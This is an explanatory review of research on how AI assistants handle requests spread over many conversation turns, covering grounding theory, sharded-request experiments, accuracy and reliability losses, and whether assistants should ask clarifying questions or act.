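# Long conversations with AI assistants: do misunderstandings build up, and when should the assistant stop asking and act?

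## How an assistant follows a conversation, and four ways it can go wrong

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude take requests in ordinary language and reply with answers, documents or computer code. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text in response to text. People seldom put everything they want into one message. They ask for something, look at the result, add a detail, and sometimes change their mind. A user's message and the assistant's reply together make a *turn*, and a task may take two turns or two hundred. Whether the extra turns help is in dispute. Several research groups have found that models do worse when the details of a task arrive bit by bit, yet assistants have begun to ask users more questions, which adds turns.

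Suppose a sales manager has connected an assistant to the company's records and types "write the sales summary for the board". The company keeps its figures by quarter and by year, and she does not say which to use. Her request is *underspecified*, meaning it leaves out something the assistant needs to know to do what she wants. The assistant can ask a *clarifying question* about which period she means, or it can pick one and start writing.

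### What the model reads at each turn

Unlike a colleague who took on the summary, a chat model starts afresh each time, with no memory of the conversation. OpenAI tells developers that each request for text is "independent and stateless", so the application has to send the earlier messages again along with the new one, including the model's own replies. The model reads this record, called the *transcript*, and writes the next message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* gives the same basic rule. Both companies now also offer to store the transcript, so that the developer sends only what is new. Even then, the model works from the whole transcript, and OpenAI still charges for the earlier messages as input.

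The model's own earlier replies, its *assistant history*, stay in the transcript even if the user rejects them. After the manager rejects a quarterly draft, the model has to work out at every later turn which parts of the text still apply. Some models can take their earlier reasoning back as input. Without it, the model has the draft but no record of why it chose the quarter. The model may not have written the draft at all, since Anthropic lets developers insert replies that Claude never gave.

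Transcripts also have a maximum length, the *context window*, which developers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives it as a million tokens for the newest models, or about 2,500 pages by the company's rule of thumb. When a chat nears the limit, Claude summarises the earlier messages to make room, while the full history stays in storage where Claude can still look things up. OpenAI offers developers a similar step, *compaction*, which replaces the old messages with a shorter encrypted item. People cannot read that item, so they cannot check that it still includes "the whole year, on one page". A chat about one summary will never get that long, but an assistant that works on a project for days may well reach the limit.

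### Why people leave things out

Part of the reason is effort. On an older view, which owes much to the philosopher Paul Grice, speakers should be exactly as informative as the listener needs. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, objected that real speakers don't do this. They are short of time, they make slips, and they often know too little about the listener to judge what will be enough. Clark and Brennan proposed instead a principle of *least collaborative effort*: both parties try to minimize the work they do together, from the first words until each accepts that the listener has understood. Offering something incomplete and letting the listener help often takes less work. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, had already described this process for a single noun phrase. The speaker offers a simple phrase, and the listener either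 accepts it by carrying on or works with the speaker to repair, expand or replace it until both accept it. For example, "the sales summary" may be enough for a colleague who wrote the last four summaries.

Other people leave the period out because they have not decided on it. Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* draws on taped interviews with librarians from the 1960s and describes four levels of a question. The first is a need that the person cannot put into words. The second is a rough description in the person's own mind, the third is a formal statement, and the fourth is the question as the librarian hears it, which the person has already changed to fit what the library can deliver. One inquirer asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* and turned out to need help with a company proposal on commercial aviation. Another wanted to verify that a certain place existed,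 and the search ended up being about rat repellents.

Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, went further, arguing that people generally cannot specify what they need to know because the lack of that knowledge is what sent them looking. They also expected the need to shift with each exchange. Of the 35 people they studied, only two had a problem for which fetching the closest-matching document looked appropriate. All 35 were looking for information they lacked, so the finding may overstate the difficulty for a manager who asks about her own figures. Still, it means that people sometimes could not have written a better request.

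### How people settle what they mean

*Grounding* is Clark and Brennan's term for how people in a conversation establish that they have understood one another. In one of their recorded examples, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". In their account, he has not succeeded in asking his question until she has checked it and he has confirmed it. Each contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which one person says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the other shows evidence of having understood it. Perfect understanding is impossible, so they stop when both believe the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes". That standard rises with the stakes, so people repeat telephone numbers back to each other but don't check most small talk.

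Clark and Brennan list three common kinds of evidence that a listener has understood: a word like "yeah", continued attention, and a fitting next move, such as an answer that fits the question. The effort each takes depends on the medium. Changing speakers takes almost no effort face to face but a lot in typed exchanges, so people who type try to do more within each turn.

An assistant's reply to the manager is a fitting next move, but a very large one. It is a finished document, and the only sign of how the model took the request may be two words in the heading. A human assistant would more likely have asked "the quarter, right?" before writing anything. *Acknowledgments* are even less useful. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, examined logs of real chats and found that assistants produce too many of them, which gives users a false sense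 that the model has understood. This stems from how developers train the models. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) contrasts the care people take to build shared understanding with training that rewards models for acting on a command directly.

### Four failures

Say the manager wanted the year from the start and the assistant wrote up the quarter. She skims the draft and types "add a breakdown by region". Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models often take such a fragment as approval of everything so far, and so the regional breakdown covers the quarter too. This is a *wrong first reading*. Liu and colleagues put the point in a formula:

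P(response | transcript) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | transcript)

The sum runs over everything the user might intend. In each term, the first factor is the model's skill at the task and the second is its skill at working out what the task is. A model that writes excellent summaries of either period, but puts nearly all its weight on the quarter, will give this manager an excellent summary of the wrong period. Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models cannot close the gap, because the missing information is not in the transcript. That is true of her opening message, but not once she has typed "I meant the whole year". If a model still writes about the quarter after that, the error needs a different explanation.

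Now suppose she did want the quarter, received it, and then heard from the chair that the board would rather see the year. Her *mind has changed*, and the assistant must follow. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) draws this distinction formally, describing an intent as a task plus a set of details, some of which the user has disclosed. Revealing a detail shows the assistant more of the same intent, while revising one changes the intent. The user may also switch tasks, say from writing the summary to emailing it. Revealing and revising can look identical in the transcript, since "make it the whole year" fits both, and the right next step is the same. A question at the start would have caught the wrong first reading, but it wouldn't have helped here, because she would have answered "the quarter" and meant it.

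*Intent drift* is a growing gap between what the user wants and what the assistant is working towards, whether the user's goal or the assistant's understanding of it has changed.

To follow a change of mind, an assistant must distinguish what the user only mentioned from what still applies, and models do this poorly even when the user ends up keeping the original request. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 414 tasks over several turns and inserted an exchange in which the user floated a change. When the user accepted the change, accuracy was 5.55 percentage points lower than in the same conversation without the exchange. When the user rejected it, accuracy was 8.06 points lower. Some of the drop comes from the added conversation itself, because two harmless clarifications in the same place lowered accuracy by 4.43 points. But accuracy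 also fell when the task, the proposal and the decision were all in a single message, by 5.74 points for an accepted change and 7.52 for a rejected one.

In a *lost goal*, the user's goal stays the same, but the assistant's output fits it less and less well over the turns. The manager still wants a one-page summary of the year in plain language, but by the eighth turn it runs to three pages of jargon. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, call this *context drift*. They measured it as the distance between a model's probabilities for the next words and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, so a high value means the model is unlike GPT-4.1, which is only indirect evidence that its output is wrong. It can also be unclear what counts as drift. In one test, they told models to write in a formal academic tone and then had the user ask for something more conversational, with personal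 anecdotes. Moving away from the formal tone is drift only if the first instruction outranks the later ones; if the user has changed her mind, the model is doing what she asked.

The last failure can happen without any misunderstanding. The assistant uses the right period throughout but counts one region twice. In the next turn it calculates the growth rate from the inflated total, and in the turn after that it recommends hiring based on that rate. This is *error accumulation*, in which earlier mistakes make later ones more likely or add to them. Shaikh and colleagues found a related pattern in logs of real chats. About 12% of messages were attempts to deal with a misunderstanding, by correcting the assistant or rephrasing the request, but right after one such message the share rose to 30%. The logs alone cannot show whether one failure caused the next, because a hard task or an exacting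 user would produce the same pattern.

The four problems can overlap. A wrong first reading is itself a mistake, and everything the assistant builds on it has the same fault.

### The user who finds out by looking

These distinctions are harder to apply when the manager has no period in mind. She asks for the summary, receives one covering the quarter, sees that one bad month dominates the page, and only then realises that the board should see the whole year. Because she had not chosen a period when she asked, the assistant did not misread her and she did not change her mind.

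Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, built a simulated user that works this way. Its wishes form a tree from vague to specific ("an animal", "a pet", "a cat"), and it can state only those it has discovered so far. A reply uncovers the next wish by asking about it directly or by showing an example of it. An open question such as "What type of pet?" uncovers nothing. Kim and colleagues told two small models to help users find out what they wanted. One, Llama, mostly asked questions that the simulated users could not answer, and the share of wishes it uncovered in drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. The other, Qwen, offered concrete options, and its share in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. The designers built the simulated user to be unable to answer open questions, so the result mainly shows what follows if real people are like that.

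The first draft was probably not a failure, because the manager learned something from it that no question about tone or format would have shown her. Once she types "the whole year", the four categories apply again, and an assistant that keeps writing about the quarter has failed to follow her. Librarians long ago had a routine for requests like hers. Taylor describes them making a brief search and coming back to ask, "Is this what you mean?" He also noticed that people who cannot say what they want can often say why they want it. An assistant that asked what the board had to decide might get an answer where "quarter or year?" would not.

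### Whether turns do harm, and whether asking beats guessing

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared requests given complete in one message with the same requests spread over several turns. Average performance fell from 90% to 65% when the requests were spread out. This doesn't mean that an assistant should keep conversations short and ask nothing, because a conversation that does worse than a complete request can still do better than acting on an incomplete one. The manager has already sent her incomplete message, so the assistant can only ask about the period or guess it.

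Asking also affects the person who answers. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation. Everyone received one sound recommendation and two that broke a requirement they could have checked. Those who had answered questions felt better understood, spent less time examining the recommendations, and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were most likely to let an error through when it involved something a question had touched on. Both groups received the same number of planted errors, so the experiment did not measure the main benefit of a question, which is that it can prevent some errors. That benefit has to be weighed against less careful checking. After telling the assistant "the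 year", for example, the manager may look less closely at the annual figures it gives her.

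## Does giving a request piece by piece lower accuracy?

Most of the evidence that extra turns do harm goes back to one experimental design. Laban and colleagues took about 600 tasks from existing tests and compared giving the model each request all at once with giving it the same request in pieces, so that only the delivery changed. Most earlier tests of long conversations set a new small task at each turn. Graders could mark each task separately, but they couldn't tell how the same work would have gone in a single message.

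### One problem in five messages

One task is a school arithmetic problem. Jay is getting ready for a snowball fight with his sister. He can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

Laban and colleagues split this request into five pieces, which they call *shards*. The first piece always gives the aim of the request, here "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The other four give the details: the fight is with his sister, he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A *premature answer* is a complete solution offered before the user has supplied the information it depends on. For example, a model that answers before it receives the detail about melting will probably arrive at three hours, which fits the earlier pieces but is wrong.

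Each model received each task in three forms. In the *full condition*, it got the original request in one message. In the *sharded condition*, it got one piece of the request per turn. In the *concatenated condition*, it got all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list. This last condition controls for rewording, because splitting a request also changes its wording. If a model does well with the bulleted list but badly with the separate turns, the rewording can't be the cause.

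A second language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. This *user simulator* has all the pieces and at each turn picks the one that best fits the conversation. The assistant isn't told that anything is missing, but it can ask clarifying questions. If it asks how many snowballs Jay wants, the simulator can answer with the 60. Whenever the assistant commits to a complete answer, the software marks it, and the conversation ends once an answer is right or the pieces run out. Only the best attempt counts, which favours the sharded condition. An assistant that answers "three hours" and later corrects this to "five hours" gets full marks. Laban and colleagues read several hundred conversations and found that simulation errors had put the assistant at a disadvantage in fewer than 2% of them.

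Arithmetic is one of six kinds of task. The others are writing Python functions, writing database queries, giving commands to other software (such as a music player), writing captions for tables, and summarising a set of documents with citations. Captions and summaries get a score from 0 to 100, while answers to the other four are marked right or wrong. The study tested fifteen models, from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Running each task ten times in each condition produced more than 200,000 conversations.

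### Aptitude and unreliability

A model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. For each task, Laban and colleagues calculate three numbers from the scores of the ten runs, S₁ to S₁₀:

P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₁₀) / 10

A = 90th percentile of the ten scores

U = A − 10th percentile of the ten scores

P is the average score. A is *aptitude*, roughly the model's score in its best runs, and U is *unreliability*, the gap between its scores in its best and worst runs. Each number is then averaged over all the tasks.

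They illustrate the difference with an invented model that attempts ten tasks ten times each. Given complete requests, it always solves nine of them and never solves the tenth, so its average (P) is 90, its aptitude (A) is 90 and its unreliability (U) is 0. Given the requests in pieces, its average drops to 60. This could happen because it solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four, which lowers aptitude to 60 and leaves unreliability at 0. It could also happen because it solves each of the original nine tasks in only six or seven runs out of ten, which leaves aptitude at 90 but raises unreliability to 90. Users could learn which tasks to avoid in the first case but not in the second, where any of the nine might fail today and work tomorrow.

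These measures are coarse for tasks with a right and a wrong answer. Over ten runs of a task, aptitude is 100 if at least two runs succeed, and unreliability is 100 if at least two succeed and at least two fail. If a model's chance of success on every task drops from 95% to 65%, its aptitude will barely change, but its unreliability will go from near 0 to near 100. Stable aptitude therefore means that the model can still solve the task sometimes. P is the more useful measure for someone who tries only once.

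### What the experiment found

Laban and colleagues summarize the drop in their introduction as a fall from 90% to 65%, but the scores in their results table, averaged over all models and tasks, fall from about 67% to about 40%. The introduction's figures are close to those of a strong model on the four right-or-wrong tasks, where OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 94% and 63%.

The 39% drop that people usually quote is relative. For each model and task, Laban and colleagues divided the score when the request came piece by piece by the score when it came all at once, then averaged the ratios. A small loss in points therefore counts heavily on tasks where models already score badly. GPT-4o's 13-point loss on summaries, from 23.9 to 10.6, counts slightly more than its 51-point loss on database queries, from 93.6 to 42.3. Still, every model did worse on every task when the request came piece by piece.

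Rewording explains little of the drop in accuracy. When models received all the pieces in a single list, they kept 95.1% of their score on the original requests, on average. That figure is partly due to selection, because Laban and colleagues had removed any request for which the list scored less than 80% of the original in trial runs. But they used the same remaining requests when they gave the pieces one turn at a time, so the further drop must come from spreading the pieces over turns.

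Aptitude fell by about 16%, from roughly 76 points to 65. Unreliability rose by 112%, from about 24 points to 50. The increase was largest for models that had been dependable. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 13 points to 50, while Llama 3.1 8B, already erratic, went from 49 to 56. Better models are also more consistent when given complete requests, but that advantage mostly disappeared in conversation. Reasoning at length before answering didn't help either, as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 lost 36% and 39%, about the same as the rest.

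The loss depended heavily on the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 78.0 to 65.6 on Python functions but from 95.4 to 33.3 on software commands. On a seventh task, translating a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not get worse. Each pair of sentences can be translated mostly by itself, so the model can add to its earlier work without revising it. In the snowball problem, by contrast, the melting changes the whole answer. Laban and colleagues expect a loss when the model has to produce something new, the request has several parts, and each part affects the entire result. A board summary would fit that description if the manager supplies the period it covers late, but probably not if she asks for one more paragraph at the end.

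Laban and colleagues also tested whether the number of pieces matters. They took 31 tasks with eight pieces each and regrouped the pieces into two messages, three messages, and so on. For GPT-4o, the gap between best and worst runs was 19 points with a single message, 49 with two and 71 with eight. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 32, 45 and 56. They conclude that any split makes the models less reliable and that the number of pieces matters little. Both models did become less reliable when the request was split in two, but GPT-4o clearly got worse as the number of pieces grew. They also point out that requests with eight pieces are more complicated than most, which may make the first split look worse than it would be for an ordinary request.

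Developers can remove almost all the randomness from a model's output by setting its *temperature* to zero, so that it picks the most likely next word each time. For GPT-4o with complete requests, this cut unreliability from about 18 points to 3. In the sharded condition, unreliability was still about 30 points, even with the simulated user's temperature also set to zero. In practice, a model's output can still vary between runs at temperature zero, and one different word early in a conversation can change everything after it.

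### Newer models

The paper describing the experiment won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and the code is public in Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026). Several groups have repeated the experiment and found the same basic result. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports matching scores on the arithmetic problems. Liu and colleagues used only the four right-or-wrong tasks and found that GPT-4o-mini's score dropped from 86.9% to 53.6% when the request was given piece by piece. In the original experiment, its scores on those tasks average 86.8% and 50.4%.

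Newer models do somewhat better, at least in the original group's tests. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026), Laban and his team reran the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward, and the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Results improved most on Python functions, where some models lost only 10 to 20%. The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the original 39% compares the sharded condition with the full one, while The Decoder describes the new figure as a comparison with the concatenated condition, which is slightly easier to match. Measured against the concatenated condition, the old drop would have been about 36%.

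Liu and colleagues found a much larger drop for GPT-5.2, whose average fell from 92.7% to 48.5%, below the 53.6% of the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini. (GPT-5.2's four scores on full requests average 91.1%, so the printed 92.7% seems to be a mistake.) DeepSeek-V3.2, run in its reasoning mode, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. Liu and colleagues take these drops as support for their view that the models are missing information, though the user has supplied every piece by the last turn of the sharded condition. They did not test the pieces joined into a single prompt, so some of the loss may come from rewording.

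The most recent rerun, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026), found smaller gaps. It tested five models on 627 requests from the same six tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between full and sharded was smallest for the two newest models, GPT-5.6 Luna (.137) and xAI's Grok 4.5 (.164), followed by GPT-4o (.193), DeepSeek V3.2 (.211) and Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba (.224). Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete requests but not the smallest gap, so a model's results on ordinary tests are a poor guide to how well it handles conversation. Scores again fell a lot on software commands and database queries, and changed least on summaries. None of these experiments covers the stronger models that developers have released since then.

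Training can also reduce the gap for a given model. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to handle requests given piece by piece and raised its accuracy on them from 44.7% to 71.7%.

### When the assistant looks things up

Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, applied the same design to such systems, using ten models, seven search methods and 750 questions that each require combining several facts. They scored answers by their word overlap with the correct ones. Scores fell by 11.7% on average when the search used everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. As in the original experiment, aptitude fell only slightly (here by 1.9 points) while unreliability rose (here by 47%). The score of one model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, fell by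 only 0.7 points, but its results varied nearly twice as much from run to run.

In the later experiment, the control condition gave a different result from the one in the original. Averaged over the seven search methods, rewording the question as a list of clues lowered accuracy by about 5.8 points, and spreading the clues over several turns then raised it by about 0.6. This seems to be because a conversation allows several searches, so a later one can find a document that the first one missed. The effect was strongest for BM25, an older method that matches words directly. Its accuracy fell 11.7 points with the rewording and recovered 5.2 over the turns. When the models answered from memory, without search, rewording lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and spreading the clues over turns lowered it by a further 1.5.

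So for these systems, much of the apparent harm from conversation comes from wording, but splitting a request across turns also does some harm. Handa and Azad also looked at pairs of runs in which both the full and the sharded version had found every document they needed. The sharded version still scored 11.6 points lower. The model had all the evidence, spread across the transcript, but more often failed to put it together.

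Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on three sets of clinical questions and found losses averaging up to 30%. But they split the possible answers across several turns, so they tested whether a model sticks to a sound judgement when offered alternatives, not how it responds when a user adds a missing detail.

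### Why the figures don't line up

The 39% figure from 2025 and the 14-point figure from late 2026 measure different things, so they can't be read as a trend.

| Experiment | Tasks | Sharded compared with | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues, 15 models | six kinds | full | about 27 | 39% |
| Rerun reported by The Decoder | six kinds | concatenated | not given | 33% |
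| Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | four kinds | full | about 43 | about 47% |
| Li and colleagues, five models | six kinds | full | 14 to 22 | about 25% on average |
| Handa and Azad, ten models | questions with search | full | 5.1 | 11.7% |

The size of a loss looks different in points and in percentages, because 20 points is a quarter of a score of 80 and half of a score of 40. It also depends on the choice of tasks. Liu and colleagues left out captions and summaries, where scores are low and a model has few points to lose. They also revealed the pieces in a fixed logical order, while the original simulator chose whichever piece suited the conversation.

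The original experiment scores a model on its best answer in the conversation, while Li and colleagues score only the last, which should make accuracy in the sharded condition look lower in their experiment. But GPT-4o, which was tested in both, lost about 28 points in the original and 19 in theirs. Li and colleagues also ran their models at temperature zero and capped the length of each reply, and OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o in the meantime. It isn't clear which of these differences is responsible, but the nine-point gap is larger than the gaps between most of the models Li and colleagues compare, so only comparisons within one experiment are much help in judging which model handles sharded requests better.

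Across the experiments, current models tend to do worse on tasks in which each detail changes the whole answer when the details come one at a time. The drop varies from almost nothing to half the score.

### "Turns do harm, so do not ask"

Someone could take this as a case against clarifying questions. The argument would go like this:

1. A model does worse when the details of a request arrive over several turns than when it has all of them at the start.
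2. If the model asks a clarifying question, details will arrive over several turns.
3. So a model that asks will do worse.
4. So it should act on the first message.

The first premise is well supported, with the exceptions already mentioned, and the second is true almost by definition. The third step is flawed because it omits the baseline against which the model will do worse. In the experiments, that baseline is a complete request, which is no longer an option once the user has sent an incomplete one.

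The experiments compare a model's score on a complete request with its score when the missing details arrive later. Whether the assistant should ask for those details depends on how much better it scores when they arrive later than when it acts on the incomplete request and hears nothing more. It also depends on the time and effort the extra turn takes. A model can score far lower with late details than with a complete request, and still score far higher than it would without those details.

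The snowball problem is an extreme case because the first message contains only the fact that Jay wants to be ready for a snowball fight. The model cannot work out the answer, five hours, from that, so G is practically zero. In the sharded condition, GPT-4.1 solved 71% of the arithmetic problems, which is well below its 92% on complete requests but far above zero.

Guessing has better odds when there are only a few possibilities. The manager's sales summary, for example, covers either the quarter or the year. Suppose the assistant writes a good summary 90% of the time when it knows the period from the start, and 65% of the time when it learns the period in the second turn. If it guesses the period and is right with probability *p*, its chance of writing a good summary of the right period is 0.9 × *p*. Asking is better when this is below 0.65, which happens when *p* is below about 72%. The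 assistant should therefore ask if the two periods are equally likely, but write about the quarter without asking if nine managers in ten mean the quarter.

The argument is partly right. If the second turn didn't lower accuracy, asking would give 90% accuracy and would beat any guess short of certainty, leaving aside the time it takes. Because the second turn does lower accuracy, some questions that would otherwise be worth asking are not. A policy for when to ask has to weigh this loss against the chance that the guess is wrong.

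The 65% figure is probably too pessimistic for an assistant that asks questions, because Laban and colleagues did not require their models to ask any. On four of the six tasks, the models usually gave a complete answer in the first turn and then had to revise it as more pieces came in. The scores for requests given in pieces therefore mostly describe assistants that guess before they have the details. On the other two tasks, conversations went better when the model waited longer before its first full answer. Waiting was not randomly assigned, so the tasks on which models waited may have differed in other ways, but the pattern favors waiting over answering early.

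Acting at once may not even save a turn. If the assistant guesses the quarter and the manager wanted the year, she will write back, so the details will still arrive over two turns, and the transcript will also contain a finished summary of the wrong period. To measure how much worse this is than asking first, an experiment would have to give the same incomplete request under three conditions: the model asks first, the model guesses and the user replies, and the model guesses and the user never replies. None of the experiments above compares all three.

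The finding supports advising users who already know all the details to put them in one message. People find this harder than it sounds. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment by Chang and others in which annotators could see a complete instruction and had to convey it to a model by chatting. They conveyed all of it only 34% of the time.

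## Why models do not recover from an early wrong guess

In the sharded condition, models often give a wrong answer even after the last piece arrives, when the transcript contains everything they need. A model that guessed too early should be able to correct itself at that point. In the snowball problem, for example, "three hours" is a fair answer until the user mentions the melting, and correcting it to "five hours" takes one more line of arithmetic.

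Laban and colleagues examined their simulated conversations and proposed four reasons: models answer too early, build on their own earlier answers, neglect what the user said in the middle of the conversation, and write too much. Liu and colleagues think the cause is instead a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them. Both groups support their explanations with patterns in the scores, but those patterns could have several causes. Better evidence comes from experiments that alter the transcript, for instance by deleting the model's earlier replies, and then have the model answer again.

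### Answering before the details arrive

In the original experiment, software sorted each reply into one of seven kinds, including a complete answer, a single clarifying question, a discussion of the problem and a refusal. The timing of the first complete answer varied much only on two tasks, arithmetic and Python functions. For those tasks, Laban and colleagues grouped the conversations by that timing and averaged the scores of all fifteen models.

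| First complete answer comes in the | Average score |
|---|---|
| first fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| second fifth | 40.5 |
| third fifth | 51.7 |
| fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| last fifth | 64.4 |

GPT-4o's score rises from 36.0 to 90.4. Laban and colleagues write that every model did better when it answered later. This is broadly right, but the trend breaks at the end for a few models. DeepSeek's R1, for example, scores 66.4 in the fourth group and 50.2 in the last. They attribute the overall trend to the assumptions a model has to make to fill the gaps when it answers early, which stay in the transcript and later conflict with what the user says.

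The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The time a model waited before answering was not assigned at random, and the way timing is measured may also create part of the pattern. A correct answer ends the conversation, so if timing is a share of the turns that took place, a correct first answer always falls in the last group, and the earlier groups contain only conversations whose first answer was wrong.

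Liu and colleagues defend models that answer early. Developers train models to be helpful and often penalise evasive replies, so a model that lacks details assumes what a typical user would want and gives a provisional answer. In their view, this does little harm as long as the model can drop that answer when the user gives more details.

### Adding to the old answer instead of replacing it

The length of the answers suggests that models do not drop an early wrong guess. In the sharded condition, a model's first Python function, database query or summary is about as long as its answer to the complete request, but each further attempt is longer. By the end of a conversation, answers on these tasks and on table captions are 20 to 300% longer than answers to complete requests. Even correct answers are longer in the sharded condition, where Python functions averaged 850 characters, compared with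 668 in the full condition, and database queries averaged 129, compared with 113.

Laban and colleagues call this *answer bloat* and take it as a sign that the model keeps its old assumptions and builds around them. In the board summary example, an assistant that learns late that the manager wants the whole year might add an annual section and leave the quarterly one in place.

Longer replies also tend to go with worse results in general. Laban and colleagues sorted the ten runs of the same model on the same task by average reply length, so differences in difficulty between tasks cannot explain the result. On five of the six tasks, the runs with the shortest replies did better than those with the longest. For database queries, the average score fell from 43.8 in the shortest fifth to 31.3 in the longest. Software commands were the exception, where the score rose from 41.5 to 50.8. Long replies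 may do harm because they have room for more assumptions. But a run that has already gone wrong may also produce longer replies, as the model tries to reconcile new details with its old answer.

### Replaying the conversation without the old replies

Li and colleagues tested directly whether the old replies do harm. Their method has four steps:

1. A model goes through an ordinary sharded conversation, and the software records every message.
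2. The software keeps the user's messages as they were and replaces each of the model's replies, except the last, with the word "Acknowledged".
3. The same model reads this edited transcript and writes a new final reply.
4. The same grader scores the new reply, and the difference from the original score is the effect of the edit.

In the snowball conversation, the model would read the five pieces in their original order, with "Acknowledged" wherever it had written "three hours".

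Removing the old replies raised the average score across 2,973 conversations from .550 to .577. This closed roughly a seventh of the gap between the full and sharded conditions, which averages about .19 for the same five models. The effect varied widely by model and task. Four of the models gained about .07 on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost .149. Scores on software commands rose by .223, with gains for all five models, but scores on Python functions fell by .133. Li and colleagues do not establish why. One possibility is that a half-finished function is worth keeping because most of it will still be needed, whereas a short command is easy to rewrite from scratch.

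On the tasks with a right and a wrong answer, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). The net gain was 108 successes across 1,924 conversations, or 5.6 percentage points.

Some of the harm may come from the method. The user's messages stay fixed, and a few of them may make sense only as replies to the model's messages. If the model asked how many snowballs Jay wants and the user typed "60", deleting the question leaves a number with no context. Because the user's messages are fixed, the experiment also cannot show how a user would have reacted to a different reply.

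Some of the rescues would have happened anyway, because any second attempt turns some failures into successes. To measure this, Li and colleagues took 40 conversations in which Qwen3-14B had done badly and had it rewrite the last reply twice, once with the transcript unchanged and once with the earlier replies replaced. It scored .358 higher with the edited transcript than with the unchanged one, so the edit does more than a plain retry, at least for this small model. The gain is far above the overall average because it covers only conversations that had gone wrong.

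Replacing a long reply with one word also shortens the transcript, which might help by itself. To test this, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" in 264 conversations until it filled as many words as the original reply. The gain was .068, compared with .069 for the single word, so the content of the replies seems to matter rather than their length. Long replies may still do harm by containing more assumptions.

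### Which replies do the damage

Deleting every reply removes the useful ones along with the harmful ones, so Li and colleagues next edited one reply at a time. They picked 237 conversations in which a model had done well when given the complete request and worse when given it in pieces. They replaced a single reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model rewrite all its later replies to the same user messages. They then went back and did the same for the next reply.

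In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one such edit improved the result. Where answers were either right or wrong, a single edit turned failure into success in 76 of 157 conversations. But on average, 57.6% of the replies in a conversation made no difference when replaced, while 31.5% had been hurting the result and 10.8% had been helping.

The 63.7% needs some discounting because each conversation had about six replies to edit, which gives about six chances for a lucky rerun, and a conversation that has already failed a right-or-wrong task cannot get worse. For 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations, Li and colleagues compared each edit with a rerun from the same point without the edit. The average gain was .085. Of 219 edits, 57 did better than the plain rerun, 127 did the same and 35 did worse. The effects are also unstable. When they repeated 60 of the largest twice at temperature zero,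 only 43 came out the same way each time.

No simple rule predicted which replies should be removed. Harmful replies were about as common far from the end of a conversation as near it. Qwen3-14B did not give harmful replies more *attention* (the weight a model gives to each earlier part of the text as it writes) than replies that made no difference, and no other internal measure identified harmful replies on every task. Li and colleagues could identify them only by trying each edit and checking the result against the correct answer, which an assistant in use doesn't have.

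### Leaving out replies in real chats

In real conversations, users often refer to what the assistant wrote. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* describes a test of GPT-5.2 and three smaller models on 350 logged chats of five to ten turns. Each model answered the user's messages once with the full transcript and once with a reduced one, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better.

Quality was comparable to the full transcript for three of the four models when one-sentence summaries replaced the assistant's earlier replies, but for only one when a bare placeholder replaced them. About 36% of the later messages were new requests that needed no history, but others depended on it. For example, one user asked for references and then typed "The second one is not working", which a model cannot understand without seeing the list it gave.

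The same research group also looked for errors that spread from one reply to the next, which they call *context pollution*. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the judge, found it in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%), and 59 of 150 conversations had at least one case. Most often, the model kept to the approach of an earlier reply when the user had just asked for something else. One user had code for plotting complex data with a method called UMAP and asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. When the transcript included the old code, a model copied over a UMAP setting and introduced a bug, but the new code was correct when the old code was left out.

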